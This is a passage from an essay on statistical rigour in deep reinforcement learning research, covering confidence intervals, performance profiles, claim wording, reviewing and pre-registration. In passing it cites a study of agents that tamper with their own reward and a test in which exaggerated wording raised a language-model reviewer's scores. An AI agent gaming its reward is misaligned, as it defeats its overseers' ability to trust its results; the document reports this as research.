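Other recent papers do follow the recommendations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests Atari agents on modified games, reports the IQM with 95% stratified bootstrap intervals. *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 95% intervals for its aggregate scores, learning curves and probabilities of improvement.

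Papers still use the label "bootstrap interval" for quite different practices. *XQCfD* (2026) uses ten runs and reports the 10th to 90th percentiles, an 80% interval that is about two thirds as wide as a 95% one. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration, uses five runs and calls the IQM with bootstrap intervals "the community accepted way to get statistical significant results". But reporting an interval does not make a result significant, and the interval may well show that it is not.

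Papers still often report headline numbers without a range. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports that a modified agent, trained on all 57 Atari games with three runs per game, beat its baseline in 90% of the games, with a median relative improvement of 83.27%. Castro and Courville co-wrote both this paper and the 2021 paper by Agarwal and colleagues. Chance cannot plausibly explain a lead in about 51 of 57 games, so the general claim is safe, but three runs per game are unlikely to support the two decimal places in 83.27%.

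Agarwal and colleagues hoped conferences would give researchers a reason to report uncertainty, and pointed to the checklist NeurIPS had introduced for submissions. One question in the version that *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions* prints is whether a paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined", or other appropriate information about statistical significance. Authors should answer yes if they give error bars, confidence intervals or tests at least for the experiments behind their main claims. They should also state which sources of variation the bars capture, such as initialisation or the data split, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error.

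The guidelines accept bars of one standard error or one standard deviation if the paper labels them. They recommend reporting two-sigma bars rather than claiming a "96% CI" when nobody has checked that the errors are normal. They set no minimum number of runs. *XQCfD* and *CIG* both answered yes; one reports 80% intervals from ten runs, and the other uses five runs per experiment.

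## What would full per-task results and more exact wording change?

A confidence interval around an average shows how much that average could vary by chance, but not which tasks the method improved on and which it got worse on. Readers can learn that only if authors report results for every task. Several formats do this, and they differ in what they leave out.

### Tables, differences and counts

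The most complete printed format is a table with a row per task, a column per method and a confidence interval in every cell. Readers can use it to check a claim about any task, but such tables get long, and comparing eight methods on the 57 Atari games takes 456 cells with three numbers in each. Each interval describes only one method, and overlap between two intervals is a poor guide to whether the methods differ.

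A plot of per-task differences avoids the overlap problem. Authors subtract the baseline's mean from the new method's mean on each task and draw the result with its own interval, usually sorted by size. For the invented six-task table, with five runs of each method per task, the plot would show these values:

| Task | A's lead over B | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +22 | +12 to +32 |
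| 3 | +6 | −15 to +27 |
| 2 | +3 | −13 to +19 |
| 6 | +3 | −15 to +21 |
| 4 | +2 | −5 to +9 |
| 5 | −18 | −30 to −6 |

One interval lies entirely above zero, one entirely below, and four include zero. For those four ties, the plot also shows how large a difference is still plausible. On task 4, a gap of more than about nine points in either direction is unlikely, while on task 3 method A could be anywhere from 15 points worse to 27 points better. However, every baseline needs its own plot, and the tasks fit on one axis only after normalisation.

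A win–tie–loss count needs three numbers per baseline (1–4–1 in the example), so a paper can print it for ten baselines in ten short lines. It leaves out the size of the gaps, and it depends on the number of runs, because more runs turn ties into wins or losses. Readers can't compare the counts of two papers if one used five runs and the other used fifty.

Authors can also release the score of every run. For Atari 100k with five runs per game, that is 130 numbers per method, and anyone can compute all the other formats from them. When Agarwal and colleagues re-examined the DeepMind Control Suite, they could apply the stratified bootstrap only to methods whose authors had supplied individual runs. For CURL, SUNRISE and one other method, they had to use a different kind of interval. They released all the runs from their own experiments, and Agarwal and Castro (2021) ask others to do the same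 in *RLiable*. But readers can't tell from a file of scores whether the authors left out any runs.

### Performance profiles

A performance profile is a curve that shows, for each score τ, the share of all runs that score higher than τ. Agarwal and colleagues took the idea from research on optimisation software, where such curves compare solving times. With M tasks, N runs per task and x_mn for the normalised score of run n on task m, the formula is

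F̂(τ) = (1/M) Σ_m (1/N) Σ_n 1[x_mn > τ]

The term 1[x_mn > τ] equals 1 if the run scores above τ and 0 otherwise. A higher curve is better. If the runs in the invented example follow normal distributions with the printed means and standard deviations, the two profiles pass through these points:

| Score τ | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A's runs above τ | 89% | 77% | 64% | 49% | 33% | 11% |
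| Share of B's runs above τ | 94% | 83% | 57% | 32% | 19% | 6% |

The curves cross at a score of about 56. Below that, B is ahead because fewer of its runs are very poor, while above it A is ahead because more of its runs score highly. B suits a reader who needs a method that rarely falls below 50, and A suits one who wants scores above 70.

Readers can also find the usual aggregates, the median and the mean, on the plot. Each curve reaches 50% at the median of the pooled runs, which is about 70 for A and between 62 and 63 for B. If no score is negative, the area under the curve equals the mean.

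Agarwal and colleagues write that when a benchmark has many tasks, one algorithm's performance profile rarely lies above another's at every score, so they pair profiles with aggregate scores. On the full Atari suite, the curves of Rainbow and IQN cross at twice the human score, and those of DreamerV2 and M-IQN cross several times below eight times the human score.

One lucky run also has little effect on a profile. With ten runs on each of 26 games, a single run can move the curve by at most 1/260, however high its score. Older profiles averaged each game's runs first, so a single run could change its game's average and move the curve by up to 1/26.

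But a profile does not show which task got worse. If A's scores on tasks 1 and 5 were swapped, its curve would stay the same, though A would now score 20 points below B on task 1 and 24 points above B on task 5.

A method can have a higher curve than another everywhere and still do worse on some tasks. If method X scores 0.9 on one task and 0.3 on another, while method Y scores 0.2 and 0.8, then X's pooled scores in ascending order are 0.3 and 0.9 and Y's are 0.2 and 0.8. X's curve is therefore never below Y's, even though Y leads by 0.5 on the second task. Agarwal and Castro tell readers that the algorithm with the higher curve is better, which is true of the pooled scores but not of each task.

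### Aggregates or single games?

Agarwal and colleagues call per-task tables "overwhelming beyond a few tasks" and note that authors often drop standard deviations to save space. They recommend performance profiles together with robust aggregates such as the interquartile mean.

Four years later, Castro, who co-wrote that paper, gives nearly the opposite advice, recommending less focus on aggregate performance and more analysis of individual games because the best settings, and probably the right training length, differ from game to game. An average over games therefore mixes results that may have different causes. Castro wants authors to ask which games show gains, whether those games have something in common, whether earlier papers found similar results on them, and whether the results change with the hyperparameters.

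The two positions partly concern different questions. An aggregate score with a confidence interval suits the claim that a method is better on a suite as a whole, while a claim that it helps in games with rare rewards requires results for individual games. Castro still recommends confidence intervals and full distributions of returns, and refers readers to the 2021 paper for them.

The stronger objection to per-game analysis is the amount of computation it needs. Agarwal and colleagues found their intervals for Atari 100k as a whole dependable with about ten runs per game, but they consider bootstrap intervals for a single task less useful when runs are few. Colas and colleagues advise at least 20 runs for a bootstrap test on one task, which for the full Atari suite would take more than 4,000 days of GPU time per method. With the usual three to five runs, much of the pattern an author sees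 across games may be noise.

A long table also gives authors many rows to choose from. If two methods are equally good on 57 independent games and authors run a two-sided test on each game at the 5% level, the new method has a 76% chance of at least one false win. Authors can then offer an explanation for that win. Castro's question about earlier papers gives some protection, because a chance win is unlikely to recur on the same game in another group's experiments.

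A paper can print the aggregate and the profile in the main text, put the per-task table in an appendix and release the scores. The dispute is then mostly about which result the abstract should mention. Neither paper tests whether one format leads readers to better conclusions than another.

### Rewriting a headline

In the invented example, the abstract could truthfully report that A achieves "the best score on five of six tasks". An exact version is longer:

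*With five runs per task, A scored 22 points higher than B on task 1 (95% interval 12 to 32) and 18 points lower on task 5 (6 to 30). On the other four tasks, A's mean was 2 to 6 points higher, and the intervals for those differences include zero. Averaged over the six tasks, A led by 3 points (−2 to 8).*

The same result as a win–tie–loss line takes less space:

*A against B, six tasks, five runs each, Welch's test at the 5% level, uncorrected: 1 win, 4 ties, 1 loss.*

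The headline suggests that A is the better choice for most tasks. A reader of the exact version learns that A is better for one task and B for another, and that the data don't settle which is better on the remaining tasks or on average. The exact version has to name the statistical test, because the result becomes one win and five ties with Holm's correction.

Authors could easily make published claims more exact. For the method of Zhou and colleagues, "consistently outperforms or matches" would become "has the highest mean on 11 of 15 datasets and trails the best baseline by up to 26 points on the other four".

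### Oh's proposal and the objections to it

Oh asks authors throughout machine learning to make this kind of change, which needs no new experiments. If a method has the best average but a narrow or uneven lead, authors should write that it "ranks first on this benchmark" or "achieves lowest average error" instead of calling it state-of-the-art. A test on two or three datasets is acceptable if the claim is equally limited.

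Oh concedes that readers may take "ranks first" to mean "state-of-the-art", and therefore wants win rates and effect sizes reported alongside it. These two measures are not enough in reinforcement learning because both are calculated from the task means alone. The hypothetical method A passes Oh's thresholds for both, though four of its five leads could be due to chance.

Oh agrees with some critics that experienced researchers already know rankings are noisy, but argues that this knowledge has not changed how people write, because the incentives still favour bold claims.

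Another objection is that authors who follow the advice on their own will lose out, because reviewers ask for state-of-the-art comparisons however a paper words its claims. Oh accepts this too and concludes that conferences have to act together, as medicine did. Medical journals adopted CONSORT, a checklist of what authors must disclose about a clinical trial, and guideline writers adopted GRADE, which rates the quality of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. Oh credits both with improving practice through honest reporting, without requiring new experiments. Oh suggests that machine learning reviewer guidelines include a question about whether a claim's wording matches the reported numbers.

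Software might do part of that checking. *RIGOURATE* (2026) uses language models to rate each claim in a paper against the paper's own evidence, from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). Its agreement with human raters was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The paper calls this substantial, but Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, would not draw even tentative conclusions from values below 0.667. Such a tool could point reviewers to claims that may be overstated, but it should not make the final decision.

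### Asking why an algorithm works

Jordan and colleagues think that better benchmark reporting will not be enough. They want scientific testing, meaning experiments on how an algorithm works, to become the main kind of evidence. Only 35% of the papers in their survey contained such experiments.

Jordan and colleagues use the example of exploration, which is how an agent learns about states and actions it hasn't tried. One family of methods adds a bonus of β/√η(s, a) to the reward, where η(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s and β sets the size of the bonus. Another starts each episode in a state chosen with probability proportional to 1/η(s), which favours states the agent has rarely visited. A benchmark would compare how much reward the methods earn. Jordan and colleagues instead asked whether the methods improve the agent's behaviour everywhere or only in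 the states it visits often.

They used a small grid of four rooms with two goals. One is ten steps from the start and pays 5, and the other is 17 steps away and pays 10. In so small a world, researchers can calculate the best achievable return from every state, v*(s), and compare it with the return under the learned policy, v_π(s):

distance = √( Σ_s (v_π(s) − v*(s))² )

Across 100 runs of each algorithm, the exploration methods improved behaviour over a larger part of the grid. The restart methods did this best, about as well as starting every episode in a random place. None came close to the optimum. Jordan and colleagues suspect that the constant learning rate is part of the reason, and leave testing this to another experiment.

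A designer learns more from this result than from a ranking, because it suggests working on the choice of starting states. But the evidence comes from a tiny grid, where researchers can count visits to every state and start the agent anywhere. Jordan and colleagues therefore keep benchmarks to check that an idea still works at a larger scale. They would accept looser experiments for this purpose because the claims would be weaker, as long as authors show where the algorithm fails as well as where it succeeds.

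Scientific testing still requires many runs, and the example used 100. When researchers can do only one, Jordan and colleagues suggest asking a different question by freezing the agent partway through training, running each exploration method briefly from that point, measuring the change and resetting. Scientific testing also doesn't prevent selective reporting, because a researcher can test several explanations and publish only the one that worked.

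### Do reviewers reward exact claims?

"One win, four ties, one loss" looks weaker than "best on five of six tasks", though both describe the same runs. Agarwal and colleagues identify this as a barrier to adopting their recommendations, since more rigour usually means more modest claims. Reviewers determine whether modest claims count against a paper.

The written rules for reviewers mostly favour exact claims. ICLR's *Reviewer Guide* (2026) tells reviewers not to reject a paper only because it falls short of the state of the art. ICML's 2025 review form asks whether clear and convincing evidence supports the claims, and the journal TMLR's first acceptance criterion is similar. The NeurIPS 2026 guidelines for the Evaluations & Datasets track tell reviewers to reward rather than punish authors for being open about limitations.

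The Reinforcement Learning Conference goes furthest. Its RLC *Review Instructions* (2025) list overclaiming as a major error, such as calling a method significantly better based on five seeds with overlapping shaded regions. They describe state-of-the-art claims as "Rarely informative. Rarely true." and tell reviewers not to criticise a method for falling short of the state of the art unless the paper sets that as its goal. Authors list their contributions on a cover page, and the area chair, who oversees the reviews, can ask them to rewrite a contribution that the evidence doesn't support.

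Reviewers do not always follow such rules. ACL's *Reviewing Advice* for 2021 acknowledged that some reviewers at earlier conferences had given low scores to any system that failed to reach the state of the art. RLC reports that many technical reviewers in 2024 clearly had not read its instructions and wrote their usual kind of review, and that some of the worst reviews came from people who had won reviewing awards at major conferences. The organisers had to read every review and ask for corrections, which they expect to become impossible as the conference grows.

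*LazyReview* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers rough evidence from language processing. The researchers labelled 500 passages from the "weaknesses" sections of 2022 reviews by the shortcut each reviewer had used to dismiss the paper. The labels, reprinted in reviewing advice from the University of Edinburgh, include "Not SOTA" and "Results Negative". Neither was among the three most common, which were unjustified demands for extra experiments, insufficient novelty and language errors. This suggests that reviewers seldom say they are dismissing a paper for negative results or for falling short of the state of the art. The data would not capture reviewers who quietly lower a score for either reason.

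ICLR's guide also prints two reviews of reinforcement learning papers as examples to follow. The one that leans towards rejection points out that an older algorithm, DQN, beat the proposed method on the game Pong. The reviewer uses this loss, without treating it as fatal, to ask whether DQN did worse on two simpler tasks only because the authors had not tuned it there. The question is fair, and the review has more serious complaints, including missing details, results that are not significant and an overclaim. Still, an author could conclude that the paper would have been safer without the Pong result.

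Reviewers can reduce part of this disadvantage for authors by asking a question that *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, suggests: "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" A paper with one simple idea that works and two reported failures should then score higher than a paper that combines all three ideas and never tests them separately.

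There is little direct evidence on the effect of wording, and it comes from AI reviewers. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) added exaggerated statements to key sections of one paper and had a language model score each version five times. The average score rose from 85.8 to 88.4. The test covered only one paper and one system, and human reviewers may react differently.

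No study seems to have measured whether reinforcement learning papers that report the tasks on which their method did worse are accepted less often than papers that omit them. Comparing published papers could not answer this, because papers with more such tasks may also have weaker methods. *Style over Substance?* (2026), which tests how writing style affects AI reviewers, avoids this problem by rewriting the same paper in several versions, collecting a separate, complete review of each and comparing the scores. A similar experiment could keep the method and data fixed and change only whether the abstract mentions the tasks on which the method did worse.

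## What would pre-registering baselines and analyses change?

Even an exactly worded claim can rest on tasks, runs and baselines that the authors chose after seeing the scores. With pre-registration, researchers make those choices before they have results, in a time-stamped document that states which experiments they will run and how they will analyse them. In a registered report, reviewers also judge the plan at that stage, and the journal or conference commits to publishing the paper however the experiments turn out.

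*Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) argues for pre-registration and registered reports in language processing. Registered reports are harder to organise than pre-registrations because someone has to find qualified reviewers, as *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) notes. A pre-registration needs only a third party willing to time-stamp a file. The online registries OSF and AsPredicted do this, and authors can keep the document private until they are ready to release it.

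### The record in machine learning

Two NeurIPS workshops tried registered reports under the name "pre-registration". The organisers' reason, given in NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, was that authors feel pressure to beat the state of the art and leave out negative results, so other groups unknowingly repeat the same failures.

The proceedings of the first workshop, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 papers, two of which have reinforcement learning in the title. *Playing Atari with Hybrid Quantum-Classical Reinforcement Learning* (Lockwood and Si, 2021) proposed a neural network that converts Atari screens into input for a quantum circuit. The other, by Eghbal-zadeh, Henkel and Widmer (2021), is about agents that must adapt to a context without being given a description of it.

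A number of people asked for a second pre-registration workshop, according to Albanie, Henriques and colleagues' *The pre-registration workshop*. The second workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted proposals and a final deadline of 7 May 2022 for the results. Only three papers reached the proceedings, according to *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021), an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp. One of them is Thodoroff, Li and Lawrence's *Benchmarking Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2022), whose published abstract still describes a proposal and gives no results. The other seven projects may have been published elsewhere or never finished, but early acceptance did not bring most of the results into the workshop's proceedings.

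Hofman and colleagues designed a lighter procedure that needs no reviewers. Before training, researchers fill in a form with the question, data, metrics and baselines. Before testing, they fill in a second form with the final model, its settings and any changes to the first. Six PhD students tried it in 90-minute sessions, predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to one option instead of listing what they might try. One student decided during training that another way of filling gaps in the data was better, but kept to the registered method.

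When Hofman and colleagues asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three of the six participants described steps that would reuse the test data. Five of the six saw benefits in the pre-registration procedure. The trial had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that pre-registration made anyone's estimates more accurate. Hofman and colleagues expect researchers to have fewer choices to make on a standard benchmark. This is only partly true of Atari, where training length, life-loss rules and the choice of games remain open.

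### Pre-registered studies in deep reinforcement learning

I found no pre-registered deep reinforcement learning studies from 2024 or 2025, though I may have missed small projects. At least five papers from 2026 describe plans fixed before the runs.

Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *BAPR*, come closest to an ordinary benchmark comparison. Their method controls a simulated HalfCheetah in which some motors occasionally reverse direction. Before training, they defined success against each of three other methods as a higher mean return, a 95% interval for the difference entirely above zero, a lead in at least 8 of 10 training runs, and a lead in at least 24 of the 30 combinations of run and test sequence. They used a five-run pilot to choose the number of runs and excluded its scores from the final results.

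BAPR averaged 3,297 against 2,287 for SAC, and the interval for the difference ran from 392 to 1,628. But BAPR led in only 7 of the 10 runs and 23 of the 30 combinations, so Zhang and colleagues state in the abstract that the registered test failed. Without the plan, they could have accurately reported a 44% gain with an interval above zero, and readers would not have noticed that the counts were missing.

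The result also depended on the choice of rule, which required at least eight wins in ten runs. Even if BAPR's true advantage were normally distributed with the measured mean and variance, ten new runs would produce fewer than eight wins about one time in nine. An interval above zero supports the claim that a method is better on average, while a high win count supports the stronger claim that it is better in nearly every run. Authors have to decide in advance which claim they want to make.

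Pre-registered rules can also fail to fit the results. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) reports a registered prediction that agents with one variance setting held fixed would keep a low-cost solution. None of the five runs did, and three of them matched none of the three outcomes the registration covered. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of neural network training registered with OSF, planned to exclude any result whose best learning rate lay at the edge of the range tested. Only two rates reached the final stage, so the best rate was always at an edge, and the rule read literally would have excluded every result.

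*StructRL* (2026) amended one of its rules twice after the rule failed. It logged the changes and counts only results on new seeds as tests of the final rule.

Readers also need some proof of when the plan was written. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), on agents that can tamper with their own reward, prints a hash of each plan, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The paper discloses that its authors neither kept the files under version control nor deposited them with a time-stamping service. The hash therefore ties the paper to a particular file, but readers have only the authors' word that the file was written before training.

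Software can require researchers to commit a plan before they run an experiment. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), a study outside reinforcement learning, the command that starts an experiment refuses to run unless the plan is identical to the committed version. Such a check works only if someone turns it on. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes writing one and later finding no evidence that it had ever run.

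### A plan for a benchmark comparison

Suppose a group has a new method, A, for simulated robot control and wants to claim that it beats SAC and PPO on a suite of twelve tasks. A plan could look like this:

| Item | Example entry | What the group can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning tasks | four named tasks | tune on the tasks it reports |
| Test tasks | the other eight, all reported | drop tasks on which A does badly |
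| Baselines | SAC and PPO from a named library, at a fixed code version | switch to a weaker rival or a weaker implementation |
| Tuning budget | 20 random settings per method from a listed range, three runs each on every tuning task | tune A harder than its rivals |
| Number of runs | 20 new runs per method and test task, all reported | keep the best runs, or add runs until the gap is significant |
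| Training length | 3 million steps | stop while A is ahead |
| Checkpoint | average return over the last 100 training episodes | report A's best moment |
| Aggregate metric | interquartile mean of min-max scaled scores, with a stratified bootstrap interval | pick the most flattering average |
| Bold rule | the best mean, and every mean that Welch's test does not separate from it at the 5% level | choose the rule that helps A |
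| Win | per task: Welch's test against each baseline, with Holm's correction over eight tasks; overall: a 95% interval for A's lead over each baseline that lies above zero | redefine success afterwards |

Pre-registering the baseline would have let Liu (2026) treat one comparison in *Auditability Is Not One Property* as confirmatory rather than exploratory. Liu trained eight agents on CartPole, a simple balancing task, and merged rules extracted from them into one policy. The merged policy beat a single agent by 42 points (95% interval 24 to 62), but Liu had picked that agent after training, by its training return. Four of the eight agents reached the maximum score of 500, and the merged policy scored 294 points below the best one. Liu labels the comparison exploratory because the paper's predictions were stated in advance but its baseline was not.

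The code version matters because software can change between runs. After finishing ten HalfCheetah runs, Zhang and colleagues found that the runs had used two software set-ups and that nobody had recorded the library versions. They could not rule out an effect on the scores, and ran a smaller follow-up with matching versions.

Fixing the number of runs in advance prevents a less obvious kind of selection. If a group compares two equally good methods after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 runs and stops at the first significant difference, it will find a false difference roughly 14% of the time instead of 5%. The number of runs needed also varies by task. With ten runs, Tomilin and colleagues got 95% intervals of about ±5% on their easiest tasks and ±30% on their hardest, so a plan can reasonably assign more runs to tasks that are known to be noisy.

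Researchers can register a tuning budget without predicting the best settings. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, suggest that authors state the range of settings they will search, or just the search procedure. A group can still bias the comparison by listing sensible values for A and poor ones for PPO, but readers can at least see the list.

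### What a plan leaves open

A group can register a bad comparison. If the eight test tasks happen to suit A, or if SAC and PPO are weaker than a newer method, registering the plan won't fix those faults. Hofman and colleagues make the same point about metrics that poorly measure what people care about.

A plan also covers only one set of choices. It stops the group from switching to another set afterwards, but readers still don't know whether A would win under the others. Bell and Kampman therefore recommend what psychologists call a multiverse analysis, which reports the results under every reasonable combination of choices. In deep reinforcement learning, this takes little compute for choices that need no new training, such as the aggregate metric and the bold rule. Comparing training lengths requires only longer runs with saved scores, while comparing environment settings requires new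 runs.

A group can still register a plan, see its method lose and publish nothing. A public registry would at least leave a record of the plan, but a file in a private repository would not. Registered reports remove the publisher's reason to reject a paper with negative results, though the seven proposals missing from the 2021 proceedings suggest that authors may still not finish.

Finally, someone has to compare the paper with the plan. One PhD student in the 2023 trial remarked that a motivated researcher could deviate from the plan without others noticing.

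### Objections and replies

In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) present the dispute over preregistration as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The sceptic says that many projects start from a wish to understand a model, not from a hypothesis, and that nobody could have listed their findings in advance. The advocate answers that exploratory work need not be registered. The sceptic then worries that registration will become a badge of honour and that supervisors will steer students towards safe, confirmatory projects. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that researchers should be able to reclassify a confirmatory study as exploratory when the results surprise them.

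A reinforcement learning project can begin with exploratory work and end with a confirmatory test. Zhang and colleagues arrived at their method through a series of failed designs and pre-registered only the final comparison.

The sceptic's objection about peeking, that researchers can look at the data before they register a plan, is harder to answer. In the sceptic's example, the physician Hippocrates examines ten soldiers with brain injuries, notices which of his ideas fits them, and registers only that one, which he already knows fits. Few language processing papers introduce a new dataset, so most plans in that field would be registered after researchers could have looked at the data.

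Deep reinforcement learning is better placed here, because every training run generates new data. Suppose a group tries twelve tasks, picks the eight where method A did best, registers those eight and trains again with new seeds. If A's lead came from luck, it should largely vanish in the new runs. If A is better on those eight tasks and worse on the other four, the new runs will confirm the lead, and readers will still think A is more general than it is. New runs also offer no protection against a group that presents old runs as new.

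The amount of compute is a more practical worry. The example plan needs 240 tuning runs and 160 test runs per method, 1,200 in all, which is ten times as many as a table of eight tasks with five runs and no tuning. Registration itself adds little of this, because a careful comparison needs equal tuning and enough runs with or without a plan. It adds compute directly only because pilot runs don't count towards the final result.

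Small studies still take little compute when they are pre-registered. The four registered rounds of *Satisfied, Not Solving* comprised 43 runs and took 12.8 hours on one desktop-class computer. For larger studies, the plan can include a budget rule. *Sandman* (2026), which compares ways of running language model training, fixed a deadline in advance, and the last two pairs of runs could start only if they met it. Both pairs started before anyone had read an evaluation. Bell and Kampman add that registered reports could save computing, because reviewers can point out a design fault before the runs start.

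Some researchers fear that rivals will copy a published plan. Time-stamping the plan but keeping it private mostly solves this problem. Reviewers see the idea earlier in a registered report, but they also see it in an ordinary submission. Van Miltenburg and colleagues think registered reports would discourage researchers from rushing out error-prone work to be first, while Søgaard and colleagues warn that pre-registration may encourage people to stake early claims.

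The shortage of reviewers is a serious problem, but only for registered reports. The 2021 workshop thanked 70 reviewers for a round that accepted ten proposals, and the Reinforcement Learning Conference already struggles to get careful reviews of finished papers. The advocate in the dialogue replies that a reviewer who has read the plan needs less time for the paper. That would help only if the same people reviewed both.

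### Partial substitutes

Researchers can get some of the benefit without registering anything. CORL, the library of offline algorithms by Tarasov and colleagues, comes with full training logs, so a group can use baseline scores that others produced before the new method existed. The group cannot weaken these baselines by tuning them less, but it can still choose among sources, which can disagree as widely as those for CQL on AntMaze. The protection is complete only if the group names its source before seeing its own scores.

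Separate tuning tasks work in a similar way, but readers have to trust that the authors never tuned on the test tasks. In the contests that Hofman and colleagues describe, readers don't need that trust because an organiser keeps the test answers secret. An organiser in reinforcement learning could do the same by holding back whole tasks or game levels and training or testing the submitted agents on them.

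The easiest substitute for pre-registration is to measure the final result on fresh seeds. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) does this in an automated research system, where a language model repeatedly edits the settings of a program that trains spacecraft controllers. Before each run, the model must write down a numerical result that would count as failure. When the search stops, the system measures how much scores vary between seeds, retrains the best configuration on new seeds, and removes the model's edits one at a time to see which of them matter. It counts an improvement only if it exceeds the measured noise by a fixed margin. Jain and Linares also give a random search over the same settings the same budget per attempt, a form of equal tuning.

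*RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to evolve reinforcement learning algorithms, retrained the winning programs for PPO and DQN and reported the new scores. On seven of nine tasks, this correction lowered the scores that had won selection by 0.001 to 0.071 on the paper's fitness scale.

New seeds do not stop researchers from changing the number of runs after seeing the results. On MountainCar, the winning program either reaches the goal, for a return of about −130, or fails with −200. Three runs included two failures and averaged −178.6, so the authors increased the number of runs to ten, of which eight succeeded, and reported −144.9. They explained the change and also gave the baseline ten runs, all of which failed, so the gain looks real. But researchers who add runs only after an unlucky draw will overstate their results on average. Fixing the number of runs in advance would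 have removed this source of bias.

Independent re-evaluation catches the most problems, because the people who do it did not choose the tasks, baselines or settings to suit the new method. It is also the slowest and most expensive option, as the Atari 100k re-runs by Agarwal and colleagues illustrate. Bell and Kampman point to *Many Labs*, a series of psychology replications that many laboratories ran without the original authors or their materials. They suggest that machine learning groups try the same, working from the paper without its code. In deep reinforcement learning, a failed replication of this kind would be hard to interpret, because a detail that matters may appear only in the code, as Patterson and colleagues found with SAC.
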